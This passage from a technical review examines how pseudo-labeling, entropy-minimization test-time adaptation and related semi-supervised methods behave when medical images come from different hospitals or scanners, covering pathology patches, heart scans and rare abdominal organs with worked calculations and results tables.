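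Sagawa and colleagues claim that refreshing pseudo-labels during training "might hurt generalization," and the evidence supports no stronger claim. A direct test would run one method twice on the same patches, changing only how often it updates the pseudo-labels. The same question applies to language models that train on their own judgments.

SwAV avoids the problem because it uses no pseudo-labels. Its accuracy at hospital 5 was within one point of its accuracy at the training hospitals. But pretraining took about three days on four graphics processors, while the other image methods needed less than a day on one. SwAV's success at hospital 5 also doesn't generalize well. Self-supervised pretraining had lowered accuracy on the TMED-2 heart images, and in the WILDS experiments SwAV reduced the score for identifying animals in photographs from 32.2 to 29.0. The unlabeled animal photographs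 came from different cameras than the test photographs, and no method improved on the baseline on this task.

### Adapting a model while it is in use

A hospital can also let a finished model adjust itself to new images as they arrive. In test-time adaptation, the model receives images without labels, no longer has access to its original training data, and updates itself after each batch. The most common approach is entropy minimization. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is:

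H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i. With two classes and natural logarithms, a prediction of 50% and 50% has an entropy of 0.69. A prediction of 90% and 10% has 0.33, and one of 99% and 1% has 0.06. Lowering the entropy makes the model more certain of the answer it already favors, much as training on a pseudo-label does. Sagawa and colleagues note that self-training and entropy minimization are equivalent in certain formulations.

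Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, used the labeled Camelyon17 patches to study how this can go wrong. They trained a model at one hospital, adapted it at another and tested it on patches held out from the adaptation. Their account of the failure runs as follows, with hospital 2 as the training hospital and hospital 5 as the new one:

1. During training at hospital 2, the network learns features that place normal patches in one cluster and tumor patches in another. A decision boundary runs between them.
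2. Patches from hospital 5 look different, so their features shift. Many tumor patches land on the normal side of the boundary and mix with the normal ones.
3. The model now calls 85% of the patches normal, although only half are. Adaptation has not yet begun.
4. Entropy minimization pushes each patch's features further into the side where they already lie. Patches with similar features receive similar updates, so the mixed group moves together and becomes tighter.
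5. The growing group draws in more of the tumor patches near the boundary. Each update therefore starts from more lopsided predictions than the last, until the model calls everything normal.

The boundary cannot move to correct this. Tent, the standard method of this kind, changes only the settings that scale and shift features in the network's normalization layers and leaves the final classifier unchanged.

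| Training → new hospital | Truly normal | Called normal before adaptation | Called normal after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 4 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| 2 → 5 | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

At hospital 5, the model collapsed after adaptation and missed every tumor. It had already performed poorly before adaptation, with a balanced accuracy of 64.2%. That figure and the share of patches it called normal imply that it had found about 29% of the tumor patches and recognized about 99% of the normal ones. At hospital 4, the same procedure brought the predicted shares of tumor and normal patches close to the true shares.

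The hospital 4 figures seem inconsistent. If the model called 62.8% of patches normal when 49.8% were, at least 13% of its answers must have been wrong, but the paper elsewhere reports a balanced accuracy of 92.2% at that hospital. The starting bias there may have been smaller than the table suggests. This doesn't affect the collapse at hospital 5, where the figures are consistent.

The mechanism is easier to see in ordinary photographs. Nielen and colleagues tested a model on ImageNet pictures with artificial fog. Before adaptation, the model labeled 25.5% of the pictures "geyser", presumably because fog looks like steam, although only 0.2% showed geysers. After entropy minimization, it labeled 99.3% of them "geyser".

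Tent also failed on pairs other than hospitals 2 and 5. With five hospitals, there are 20 ways to choose one for training and another for adaptation, and Tent fell to about 50% on a substantial fraction of them. Its average over all 20 was still 87.9%, slightly above the unadapted model's 87.4%, because gains on some pairs offset the collapses on others. A hospital could not tell from this average whether Tent would improve or worsen its own results.

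Running accuracy can also hide the failure, because a model may classify thousands of images well and collapse only near the end. The team therefore measured accuracy with the final, fully adapted model.

One earlier explanation for collapse was that a few images cause unusually large updates. Nielen and colleagues tested this by ranking images by the size of their first update and adapting models on different parts of the ranking. Leaving out the images with the largest updates did not prevent collapse, and including them did no harm where adaptation otherwise worked. They conclude that large updates are a symptom of a model that is already collapsing. Their experiments support the idea that a lopsided start is the main warning sign, but don't establish how lopsided it must be to predict collapse.

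### Equal weight for each predicted class

The team's remedy gives less weight to images in the class that the model predicts too often. It multiplies the entropy of each prediction by

weight = 1 / (K × share)

where K is the number of classes and "share" is the fraction of images for which the model predicts that class. At hospital 5, K is 2 and the predicted shares are 0.85 and 0.15. A patch called normal gets a weight of 1 / (2 × 0.85), or about 0.59. A patch called tumor gets 1 / (2 × 0.15), or about 3.33. Out of 100 patches, the 85 "normal" ones have a total weight of 50, and so do the 15 "tumor" ones. The large group can no longer dominate the update.

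The weights change gradually because the method keeps a running estimate of each share, which starts at 1/K and moves a tenth of the way toward the current batch's value at each step. This stops a single unusual batch from causing extreme weights.

With this change, none of the 20 pairs collapsed, and average balanced accuracy on Camelyon17 rose to 96.5%. Although the method doesn't identify which patches are mislabeled, it works at hospital 5 because the model rarely labeled normal tissue as tumor, so nearly all the patches with the higher weight contained tumor.

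### When the disease is rare

Camelyon17's labeled patches are half tumor, so equal weights happen to match the true class balance. In an ordinary slide from the same hospitals, about 95% of the tissue is normal. If a model correctly called 95% of patches normal, the formula would adjust for that as if it were a bias, with weights of 0.53 for normal and 10 for tumor.

The heavily weighted group would also contain more mistakes. A fairly good model might find 90% of tumor patches and recognize 95% of normal ones. Out of 1,000 patches, 50 of them tumor, it would label about 93 as tumor, and 48 of those would be false alarms. Each false alarm would then count about ten times as much as a patch labeled normal, and the update would make the model more certain of it. This might not ruin the model, because equal weights do not force it to predict equal numbers, and a model whose clusters are still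 well separated might hardly change. But we can't infer from the success on balanced patches what would happen on whole slides.

The classes in the study's other medical datasets are less even in size. The table shows average balanced accuracy in percent for a ResNet, a standard image network. "Imbalance" is the ratio of the largest class to the smallest at each dataset's most uneven site.

| Dataset | Imbalance | No adaptation | Entropy minimization | With equal class weights |
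|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 1.00 | 87.4 | 87.9 | 96.5 |
| Histopantum (tumors in four organs) | 1.65 | 86.6 | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| MammoBench (mammograms) | 5.15 | 59.4 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| GliomaMRI (brain tumor types) | 28.31 | 42.9 | 44.3 | 44.0 |

The gain from equal weights shrank from 9.1 points on the balanced dataset to 1.1 on the most uneven one. With a vision transformer, a second type of network, it went from a gain of 8.6 points to a loss of 0.7. The imbalance could explain these drops, but so could the starting models, which were much weaker for the uneven datasets. The brain tumor model scored only 42.9% before adaptation, while guessing among the three types would score 33%. Nielen and colleagues attribute the small gain to this weak starting model, which had few scans to learn from.

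The team tested severe imbalance separately, but only on corrupted photographs with 1,000 classes. Equal weights raised the vision transformer's balanced accuracy by 14.2 points in that test. Equal weights did less well when many consecutive images came from the same class. With the default running estimate, the vision transformer scored 42.2%, compared with 53.0% for plain entropy minimization. A more slowly changing estimate raised the transformer's score to 56.2%. Pathology may produce similar runs, since thousands of neighboring patches come from one slide and may all be normal.

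Balanced accuracy also leaves out information a clinic needs, because it depends only on the model's final answers. The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients by their probability of disease, and no method in the study raised the average AUC by more than one point. On the mammograms, equal weights widened the ResNet's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 38.4 to 41.7 points. A radiologist who used the model's probabilities to decide which cases to read first would have gained little from the adaptation.

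### Using pseudo-labels only to choose a model

In both experiments so far, a model learned from its own guesses. A developer can also use the guesses only to compare finished models. This addresses a problem in the WILDS experiments, where the team had to choose settings using data from hospital 4 without knowing whether they would suit hospital 5.

In *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, Weill and Wang (2026) split the labeled data in two. They train candidate models on one part, and on the other they train a separate model that labels the images from the new site. They then pick the candidate that agrees best with these pseudo-labels. The pseudo-labels are probabilities, such as 0.7 for tumor, because rounding 0.7 up to 1 would favor overconfident candidates.

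Their mathematical results concern kernel models, which are simpler than deep networks and predict from the similarity between a new example and the training examples. In that setting, random errors in the pseudo-labels largely average out over many images, but systematic errors don't. Weill and Wang therefore recommend a labeling model with very little smoothing, which makes it noisier but less biased. In a test on 900 raisins of two varieties, they measured average log-loss (the cross-entropy described earlier, so lower is better) at the new "site." It was 0.428 when they chose the model by pseudo-labels, 0.502 when they chose it by the accuracy of its probabilities on in-house data, and 0.373 when they used the true labels.

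On Camelyon17, Weill and Wang used the method to decide when to stop training. They trained a large pretrained network on about 300,000 patches from hospitals 1 to 3 and saved a version after each epoch. A second model, trained on about 34,000 in-house patches, labeled about 42,000 patches from hospital 5. They used another 42,000 patches from that hospital as the test set.

| Training run | Epoch chosen in-house | Log-loss | Epoch chosen by pseudo-labels | Log-loss | Best epoch | Log-loss |
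|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.94 | 1 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 18 | 2.28 | 2 | 1.08 | 5 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 21 | 2.05 | 13 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Mean | | 2.09 | | 0.82 | | 0.43 |

In-house validation led to the selection of late epochs, after the network had overfit to the training hospitals. Using pseudo-labels led to a better choice of epoch in all three runs. Even so, the chosen models had an average log-loss of 0.82, worse than the 0.69 that a model would get by giving every patch a 50% chance of tumor. They may well have classified most patches correctly, but they were badly overconfident when wrong.

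Weill and Wang say that this experiment lies outside their theory, which assumes that the relation between image and label is the same at every hospital. There were also only three runs. But there is reason to expect that choosing a model with pseudo-labels does less harm than training on them. A wrong pseudo-label can lead the developer to choose a worse model from the list, as in the second run, but it can't change the models themselves, so the errors can't compound. The errors can still all be in the same direction, because the labeling model was trained on data from the same three hospitals as the candidates and may make the same mistakes on hospital 5's staining.

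## Heart scans from other scanners and other hospitals

The models in the Camelyon17 experiments gave one answer for each small patch of tissue. To measure how well a heart pumps, a model must classify every point in the scan so that it can outline the chambers and muscle. Unlabeled scans improve these outlines a great deal when they come from the same source as the labeled ones. When the scans come from several manufacturers' scanners, the gain depends much more on the method. Unlabeled ultrasound images from Boston did make models more accurate at hospitals in Britain and France.

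### Why outlines depend on the scanner

Scanners differ in how bright they make each tissue. *Unleashing the Power of Intermediate Domains* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats such differences in style as the main source of shift, because the same organ tends to have a similar structure in every image. A network finds the edge of the heart muscle partly from the change in brightness between muscle and blood, so different contrast can move the edge it draws.

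Small errors at the edge lower the Dice score most for thin structures. The score is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the sum of the two areas and multiplied by 100. For example, blood might fill a circle with a radius of 25 mm, surrounded by a ring of muscle 8 mm thick. A model that draws both edges of the ring 2 mm too far in would score about 92 for the blood but only 75 for the muscle.

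Batch normalization can add to the problem. Suppose a feature averages 100 on one scanner and 160 on another, with a standard deviation of 20 on each. In a batch from the first scanner alone, a value of 120 becomes +1. In an evenly mixed batch, the average is 130 and the standard deviation is 36, so the same value becomes −0.3. Three-dimensional scans use so much memory that a batch may hold only four, and one unusual scan can then change the normalized values of the other three.

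### From one source to several manufacturers

*Towards Generic Semi-Supervised Framework for Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation* (Wang and Li, 2023) presents a single framework for tasks with and without a shift. *Diverse Teaching and Label Propagation for Generic Semi-Supervised Medical Image Segmentation* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends that framework and repeats the same tests.

The easiest test uses MRI scans of the left atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers, all from one dataset. With four labeled scans, the labeled-only baseline had a Dice score of 52.6. Adding 76 unlabeled scans raised the score to between 81 and 88 with the seven standard semi-supervised methods that Wang and Li compared. With eight labeled scans, the baseline rose to 82.7 and the standard methods added four to seven points. But vMFNet scored 73.9, almost nine points below the baseline, which shows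 that a method designed for unfamiliar scanners can lower the score when the data doesn't shift.

In a harder test, the model learns from labeled CT scans and unlabeled MRI scans, then outlines four heart structures on MRI. A network trained on MRI labels scored 83.6. Two standard methods, SS-Net and BCP, scored 60.2 and 64.1, and both did worst on the heart muscle. Methods built for the shift from CT to MRI scored between 50.7 and 83.4, with the newest scoring highest, and BCP beat several of them. Neither paper reports a model trained on the CT labels alone, so we can't tell whether the unlabeled MRI scans helped or harmed the standard methods.

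The test with different manufacturers does include something close to a labeled-only baseline. It uses M&Ms, a collection of heart MRI scans from four manufacturers' machines. Models train on scans from three manufacturers, with only 2% or 5% of the data labeled, and are tested on scans from the fourth. The table gives Dice scores, and each letter stands for the manufacturer left out of training.

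| Method | A, 5% | B, 5% | C, 5% | D, 5% | Average, 5% | Average, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net (supervised) | 65.3 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 81.3 | 76.1 | 65.9 |
| BCP (standard semi-supervised) | 73.7 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 75.7 |
| vMFNet (built for shift) | 77.1 | 82.3 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 82.1 | 78.4 |
| Wang and Li | 81.7 | 85.4 | 82.2 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| Li and colleagues | 85.1 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 86.2 | 85.5 |

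With 2% of the labels, BCP beat nnU-Net by almost ten points on average. With 5%, its lead shrank to one point, all of it from manufacturer A. BCP scored 0.7 to 2.8 points lower on the other three. The smaller losses could be chance, since neither paper gives the variation between runs. The two methods also use different networks. Still, a hospital with a scanner from manufacturer D would have had little reason to prefer BCP, and would have gained almost six points from the method of Li and colleagues. vMFNet, which did badly on scans from a single source, also beat nnU-Net on all four manufacturers.

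### Keeping the labeled scans from dominating

Wang and Li blame the weakness of standard methods on the labeled scans. Expert outlines are accurate targets, so a network fits them faster than it fits pseudo-labels. If the same part of the network learns from both, it can end up overfitted to the labeled scans and their scanner. Their framework therefore separates the two kinds of training:

1. A shared encoder turns every scan, labeled or unlabeled, into features.
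2. One decoder, the part of a network that turns features into an outline, learns from the labeled scans to recover an expert's outline after the researchers have added random noise to it.
3. A second decoder also learns from the labeled scans, with extra weight on the structures that it finds hardest.
4. The framework combines the two decoders' predictions into a pseudo-label for each unlabeled scan.
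5. A third decoder trains on the pseudo-labels, and only this decoder makes the final predictions.

In a test from MRI to CT, the full framework scored 90.1. It scored 79.2 without its diffusion model, which removes noise, and 84.6 without random distortions of the scans. These comparisons are useful because they measure each part's contribution under an actual change in scan type.

Li and colleagues added a second teacher, a slowly changing copy of the third decoder like the one in Mean Teacher. They average the two teachers' predictions, giving each a weight of e^(−H), where H is the entropy of its prediction. If one teacher's entropy is 0.2 and the other's is 0.9, the weights are 0.82 and 0.41, so the more certain teacher counts twice as much.

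This relies on the teachers' confidence, which was a poor guide in the COVID-19 experiments. Using both teachers beat using either alone, with a Dice score of 91.6 on the left atrium compared with 90.8 and 90.6. But the team made this comparison only on data without a deliberate scanner shift, so it isn't clear how much the second teacher contributed to the results on M&Ms.

Wang and Li report that their method fails mostly on M&Ms, usually on the first and last slices of a scan. These scans have fewer than ten slices, which can look very different from each other, and a slice at either end has only one neighbor for comparison. The model then tends to outline heart tissue where there is none.

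### Choosing which scans to label

A hospital can accidentally create a shift when it chooses which scans to label. If one scanner produced a fifth of the archive, a random sample of three scans would include none from that scanner about half the time, while a sample of fourteen would include none about 4% of the time. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Yan, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that random selection works badly when labels are scarce and images come from varied sources, and propose using the images' features to choose which ones to label.

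Their method uses features from DINOv2, a network pretrained on unlabeled images. It first picks the image farthest from the average. It then scores each remaining image by multiplying its distance from the nearest image already chosen by a weight between 0.3 and 1 that is higher where images are dense, picks the image with the highest score, and repeats. For example, it would pick an image at distance 4 with a weight of 0.9, which scores 3.6, over an isolated image at distance 10 with a weight of 0.3, which scores 3. The labels therefore cover a wide range of images without going mostly to unusual ones.

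On breast ultrasound with 39 labeled images, this choice raised the Dice score of UniMatch V2, a recent semi-supervised method, from 74.6 to 78.1. Four other methods gained between 1.3 and 6.5 points. With 156 labeled images, those four gained between 1.3 and 3.4 points.

For heart scans, Yan and colleagues report results for the selection only in combination with a new way of mixing images. On heart MRI with three labeled patients, the labeled-only baseline scored 82.3, UniMatch V2 88.6 and the full method 90.4. On heart ultrasound with 175 labeled images, the scores were 89.9, 90.5 and 91.0. Selection probably had less room to help on heart ultrasound. In a check with 350 labels, random selection covered 97% of the clusters in that dataset, compared with 75% for breast ultrasound with 78 labels.

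No experiment in the study varied the scanner directly. Features from pretrained networks often reveal which scanner took an image, so the method may spread the labels across scanners, but Yan and colleagues did not measure this.

### Ultrasound images from Boston

An ultrasound examination of the heart typically produces dozens of images, taken from different angles as the operator moves a probe over the patient's chest. No one records which view each image shows, so software has to identify the view before it can measure anything. Huang and colleagues built a benchmark called Heart2Heart for this task and used it to test their training procedure, Fix-A-Step.

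The models learned to recognize four views from 56 labeled examinations in Boston, some of which the team set aside for choosing settings. The training data also included the 353,500 unlabeled images in TMED-2, which came from 5,486 routine examinations. No one had curated these images, and many probably showed other views. The patients in the labeled and unlabeled sets also differed. About half of the labeled patients had severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, compared with less than 10% of the general population. Severe stenosis makes the valve look thicker in two of the four views.

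The team tested the models on 120 other examinations from Boston, 7,231 images from 17 British hospitals and 2,000 images from one French hospital. None of the European images were used in training, so the test shows whether unlabeled images from one place can improve a model somewhere else. In the Camelyon17 experiments, by contrast, the unlabeled images came from the test hospital.

### Dropping an update that conflicts with the labels

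Fix-A-Step changes a standard semi-supervised method in two ways. First, it uses MixMatch's blending step to mix each labeled image with an image from either the labeled or the unlabeled set. The original labeled image always gets at least half the weight.

The other change concerns the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Training moves the model's weights in the opposite direction. Fix-A-Step computes one gradient for the labeled loss, g_L, and another for the unlabeled loss, g_U, and then updates the weights w as follows:

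w ← w − ε(g_L + λg_U) if g_L · g_U > 0

w ← w − εg_L otherwise

Here ε is the step size, and λ is the same weight as before. The dot product g_L · g_U multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. It is positive when the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees.

In a two-weight model with g_L = (3, 1), the rule keeps the unlabeled update if g_U = (1, −2), because the dot product is 3 − 2 = 1. It drops the update if g_U = (−1, 2), because the dot product is −3 + 2 = −1.

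When the rule keeps the unlabeled update, the labeled loss initially changes at a rate of

−|g_L|² − λ(g_L · g_U)

per unit of ε. Both terms are negative, so a small enough step lowers the labeled loss on the current batch. When the rule drops the unlabeled update, only the first term remains, and the same conclusion holds.

Even with this guarantee, a step can raise the loss if it is too large, and a step that lowers the loss on one batch can raise it on another. The rule also checks the update only against labeled images from Boston, so it could allow the model to learn a cue that works only there. Wrong pseudo-labels can also affect g_L, because the first change blends pseudo-labels into the labeled images.

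The rule is also stricter than necessary. In the second example, with λ = 1, the combined gradient would be (2, 3) and its dot product with g_L is 9, so a small step with both gradients would still have lowered the labeled loss. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that dropping an update may miss a chance to improve accuracy overall.

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2024) provide some independent support for using agreement between gradients. In *Generalized Semi-Supervised Learning via Self-Supervised Feature Adaptation*, they trained a model on a self-supervised task alongside its main task. On general images, the extra task tended to help more when the two tasks' gradients agreed more strongly.

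But the gradient rule accounts for the smaller part of Fix-A-Step's gain. Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 photographs, with unlabeled images all from foreign classes. FixMatch alone was 78.5% accurate. Adding only the gradient rule raised accuracy to 79.7%, adding only the blending raised it to 81.5%, and adding both raised it to 82.7%.

### Gains that carried over to Europe

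The team applied Fix-A-Step to FixMatch and two older methods, the Pi-model and VAT. The Pi-model trains a network to give the same prediction for two altered copies of an image. VAT does this with a small alteration chosen to change the prediction as much as possible. All three methods did better with Fix-A-Step in Boston, Britain and France, averaged over three ways of splitting the Boston data.

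The appendix gives exact accuracies for each view on one of the three splits. The table shows their averages, in percent, and the accuracy for the view with the worst French results.

| Method | Britain | France | French four-chamber view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled-only baseline | 88.8 | 63.4 | 28.8 |
| Pi-model | 91.1 | 62.0 | 27.1 |
| Pi-model with Fix-A-Step | 93.7 | 71.7 | 45.4 |
| VAT | 89.3 | 62.5 | 26.6 |
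| VAT with Fix-A-Step | 92.1 | 63.5 | 27.5 |
| FixMatch | 90.5 | 65.1 | 34.1 |
| FixMatch with Fix-A-Step | 92.6 | 67.1 | 36.3 |

On the British scans, all three standard methods beat the baseline by 0.5 to 2.3 points, and Fix-A-Step increased the gains to between 3.3 and 5.0 points. On the French scans, the standard Pi-model and VAT fell slightly below the baseline. With Fix-A-Step, the Pi-model beat the baseline by more than eight points, while VAT only matched it.

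This is strong evidence that gains from unlabeled data can transfer. The British images came from 17 hospitals, and the improvement held for three methods. The comparison also favored the competitors, because the team tuned the baseline and each standard method with 100 trials per split but did no further tuning for Fix-A-Step.

The French results call for more caution because this split was the worst of the three for France, and every model recognized fewer than half of the four-chamber images. Huang and colleagues suspect that the split had too few training examples of that view, but they can't explain why accuracy fell so much further in France than in Britain.

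Part of the problem was that the French images had a different range of pixel values, probably because of a different ultrasound machine and different conventions for storing images. The team corrected for this by matching the distribution of brightness in the French images to that in the Boston images, so that a pixel brighter than 70% of the French pixels received the value that was brighter than 70% of the Boston pixels. This generally improved accuracy, but adding Fix-A-Step to FixMatch or the Pi-model then gave almost no advantage. Much of Fix-A-Step's gain on the French images may therefore have come from better tolerance of unfamiliar brightness, which a hospital could also get by adjusting the images.

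The labeled and unlabeled patients differed in how often they had severe stenosis, but this mattered less because the model had to identify the view, not the disease. The same mismatch could do more harm to a model that diagnoses stenosis.

### Filtering foreign images or using them

Huang and colleagues argue that developers should try to learn from foreign images instead of filtering them out. Their main evidence comes from CIFAR-10, not from heart scans. In the six-animal task described earlier, they used the true labels to remove every vehicle from the unlabeled set, a perfect filter that no hospital could build. At every level of mismatch, standard methods with this filter did worse than methods that used Fix-A-Step on all the images.

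The filtered sets were missing most of the animals, however. At 50% mismatch, the unlabeled images showed airplanes, cars, frogs and horses, so removing the vehicles left only two of the six animals the model had to recognize. At 75% mismatch, only horses remained. Huang and colleagues mention this imbalance as a possible explanation, along with batch normalization and sensitivity to settings. The comparison also changed both the data and the training procedure. The earlier MixMatch result is cleaner evidence, because the method stayed the same and still did better with the vehicles left in.

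For heart images, the closest comparison is with OpenMatch, which tries to detect and reject images from unknown classes. Its balanced accuracy on the Boston test images was 93.2% to 94.6% across the three splits. The Pi-model and VAT with Fix-A-Step scored 95.1% to 95.7%, in less than half the training time. *InterLUDE* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also reports gains on Heart2Heart with a method that mixes the internal features of labeled and unlabeled images and does no filtering.

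Ma and colleagues take a similar approach to scanner differences. Their labeled scans all come from one center, and their unlabeled scans come from several. They paste pieces of labeled scans into unlabeled ones and vice versa, and gradually mix in the other scan's style. Each combined image has an expert's outline for at least part of it. On prostate scans, the method's Dice score was 12.9 points higher than those of competing methods.

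Mixing doesn't always make foreign images safe. MixMatch fell to chance level with the Costa Rican X-rays, and distance filters recovered much of the loss. The vehicles in CIFAR-10 were new objects in the same kind of photograph, while the Costa Rican chest X-rays looked very different. Huang and colleagues say they did not systematically study differences in appearance, so their results don't show whether a hospital should filter images from another scanner. The hospital would have to compare training with and without the filter against the labeled-only baseline, using labeled scans from the place where it plans to use the model.

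## Small organs that disappear from the predictions

The heart models outlined a few fairly large structures, but an abdominal scan shows a dozen or more organs of very different sizes. *ExiST* (Rahman, Kumar and Maass, 2026) reports that in two widely used collections, the liver makes up about half of the outlined organ volume and each adrenal gland less than 1%. When a model trains on its own labels for such scans, the small organs can drop out of its predictions. This is an example of rare-class erosion, in which uncommon classes shrink or disappear as self-training proceeds. It can happen even when every scan comes from the same source.

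### Scores of zero

In *DHC*, a separate paper from their work on heart scans, Wang and Li (2023) used Synapse, a collection of 30 abdominal CT scans with 13 outlined organs. They randomly assigned 20 scans to training, 4 to choosing settings and 6 to testing, and used the expert outlines for only 4 of the training scans.

Cross pseudo supervision, one of the methods tested, trains two networks with the same design but different starting weights. Each network labels every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) with its most probable class, and the other network trains on those labels. The table shows Dice scores averaged over three runs.

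| Training | All 13 organs | Liver | Stomach | Esophagus | Right adrenal | Left adrenal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 scans labeled | 62.1 | 94.6 | 68.4 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 29.0 |
| Cross pseudo supervision, 4 labeled | 33.6 | 91.1 | 31.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With frequency weights | 43.4 | 75.7 | 10.3 | 23.5 | 32.2 | 11.2 |
| With difficulty weights | 42.8 | 88.3 | 32.0 | 6.7 | 22.6 | 6.2 |
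| With one scheme per network | 48.6 | 85.2 | 36.9 | 13.2 | 31.4 | 10.6 |

Cross pseudo supervision outlined the liver almost as well as the model trained on fully labeled data did, but its outlines of the esophagus and adrenal glands had essentially no overlap with the real organs. When the number of labeled scans was doubled to eight, the average score stayed at about 33 and both adrenal glands still scored zero.

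The last three rows show the two weighting schemes that Wang and Li proposed. The first gives more weight to classes with few voxels in the pseudo-labels:

weight of class k = log(N_max / N_k) / (largest such logarithm among all classes)

where N_k is the number of voxels with pseudo-label k and N_max is the number in the largest class. With 1,000,000 background voxels, 100,000 liver voxels and 1,000 adrenal voxels, the weights are 0, 0.33 and 1. This recovered some of each missing organ, but it cost the liver 15 points and the stomach 21. The stomach is large but hard to outline because it is hollow, so a scheme based only on size neglects it. The second scheme therefore gives more weight to organs that the network learns slowly or outlines badly on the labeled scans. Using a different scheme for each network gave the best average.

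The damage was less complete on AMOS, a collection of 360 CT and MRI scans with 15 organs. About 11 of the 216 training scans had labels. Cross pseudo supervision scored 25.4 on the esophagus and 6.2 on the left adrenal gland, and the combined schemes raised these scores to 37.0 and 28.7. Another method, SS-Net, scored 0.0 on the esophagus, the duodenum and both adrenal glands.

### The missing baseline

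These results don't show that pseudo-labels caused the zeros, because Wang and Li didn't report a network trained on the same four scans alone. Such a network might never have learned the adrenal glands, since even the model trained on fully labeled data did badly on them.

That model may also have been a poor reference. Su, Zhong and colleagues (2026) retrained it for *Semantic Class Distribution Learning for Debiasing Semi-Supervised Medical Image Segmentation*, and it scored 48.9 and 58.0 on the adrenal glands instead of 17.9 and 29.0. They also report 50.0 on the esophagus for Wang and Li's combined method, which originally scored 13.2. With only six test scans, the score for a single organ can evidently change a lot between implementations. The zeros are harder to dismiss, because two other methods designed for uneven classes also scored 0.0 on the esophagus in the newer tests.

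Rahman and colleagues do report a labeled-only baseline, a network trained on four Synapse scans. Its average Dice score was 74.2, higher than that of any of the 19 semi-supervised methods in their comparison, all of which also used the unlabeled scans. On the esophagus, pancreas and adrenal glands, it averaged 63.1. Four labeled scans are therefore enough to learn the small organs.

But besides lacking pseudo-labels, the new baseline has a different design from the older networks, works at a finer resolution and is trained on each organ equally often. To find out what caused the original zeros, someone would have to train Wang and Li's network on the four scans alone, with everything else unchanged.

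A pilot experiment by the same team on AMOS gives better evidence that pseudo-labels can make an organ disappear from a model's predictions. The team relabeled the gallbladder's voxels as background in the pseudo-labels. The gallbladder's Dice score fell from 36.5 to 1.0, and the average over all 15 organs fell from 37.4 to 29.7. The gallbladder alone accounts for about 2.4 of those 7.7 points, so scores for other organs must have fallen too.

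This simulates an extreme case, in which the teacher misses the organ in every scan. The team found no such loss with a better starting network. Training on labels from a slowly changing teacher raised the gallbladder's score from 65.8 to 66.1, which the team attributes to the labeled-only network already finding the organ in most scans. Erosion seems to depend heavily on how often the first teacher misses the rare class.

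### How a rare class shrinks

A confidence threshold can contribute to small organs disappearing from the predictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 10,000 unlabeled cases, or 5%, belong to a rare class.

1. The threshold admits 90% of the 9,500 common cases, which is 8,550. The model labels all of them correctly.
2. It admits 20% of the 500 rare cases, which is 100. The model labels 60 correctly and calls the other 40 common.
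3. The model now has 8,650 pseudo-labels to train on, and 60 of them, or 0.7%, are rare.

The rare class has shrunk to about a seventh of its true share, although 99.5% of the pseudo-labels are correct.

What happens next depends on how the student responds. Assume that it trains only on these pseudo-labels and differs from the teacher only in having learned the new class frequencies. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it gives to the rare class are then multiplied by

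(0.0069 / 0.9931) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.13

If the teacher gave a case a 0.97 probability of being rare, the odds were about 32 to 1. The student gives the same case odds of 4.3 to 1, a probability of 0.81, so it no longer passes a threshold of 0.95. Only cases that the teacher scored above 0.993 still pass.

Suppose 30 of the 60 correctly labeled rare cases pass this threshold, the number of rare cases confidently labeled common doubles to 80, and as many common cases pass as before. The second round then has 8,660 pseudo-labeled cases, of which 30, or 0.35%, are labeled rare. The number of rare cases that pass the threshold has risen from 100 to 110, so a developer who counted only how many cases passed would miss the problem.

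In practice, the expert labels stay in the training data and slow the decline. If expert labels and pseudo-labels count equally, and 5% of the expert labels are rare, rare labels make up about 2.8% of the combined labels after the first round.

Missed organs can vanish even without a threshold. When a teacher overlooks an adrenal gland, it labels the gland's voxels as background. Rahman and colleagues show what this does to the student:

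∂(−log p_background) / ∂z_organ = p_organ

Here z_organ is the network's raw score for the organ, before conversion to a probability. The right-hand side is never negative, so each update lowers the organ's score on its own voxels, until the network gives it almost no probability there. A stricter threshold doesn't stop this if the teacher is confident that those voxels are background. Giving organ labels more weight doesn't stop it either, because the missed organ has no labels. Wang and Li's frequency weights also reduce the weight of the largest class, normally the background, to zero, which may partly explain why they recovered the missing organs.

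### Remedies and the class frequencies they assume

A developer can set a lower confidence threshold for rare classes. *Class-Specific Distribution Alignment for Semi-Supervised Medical Image Classification* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses class-specific thresholds to keep the classes in proportion when training on skin, chest and endoscopy images. In the example above, a lower threshold could admit some of the 400 rare cases that were left out. It would not correct the 40 that the model labelled common, and it would admit less reliable labels.

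Some methods derive these thresholds from the labeled set, which works only if the unlabeled images contain a similar proportion of cases. If 5% of the labeled patients have a disease, for example, such a method might mark the top 5% of unlabeled images as positive. In 10,000 images from a screening clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, it would mark 500 as positive, and at least 400 of those labels would be false. In 10,000 images from a referral hospital where 20% have it, the method would miss at least 1,500 of the 2,000 cases.

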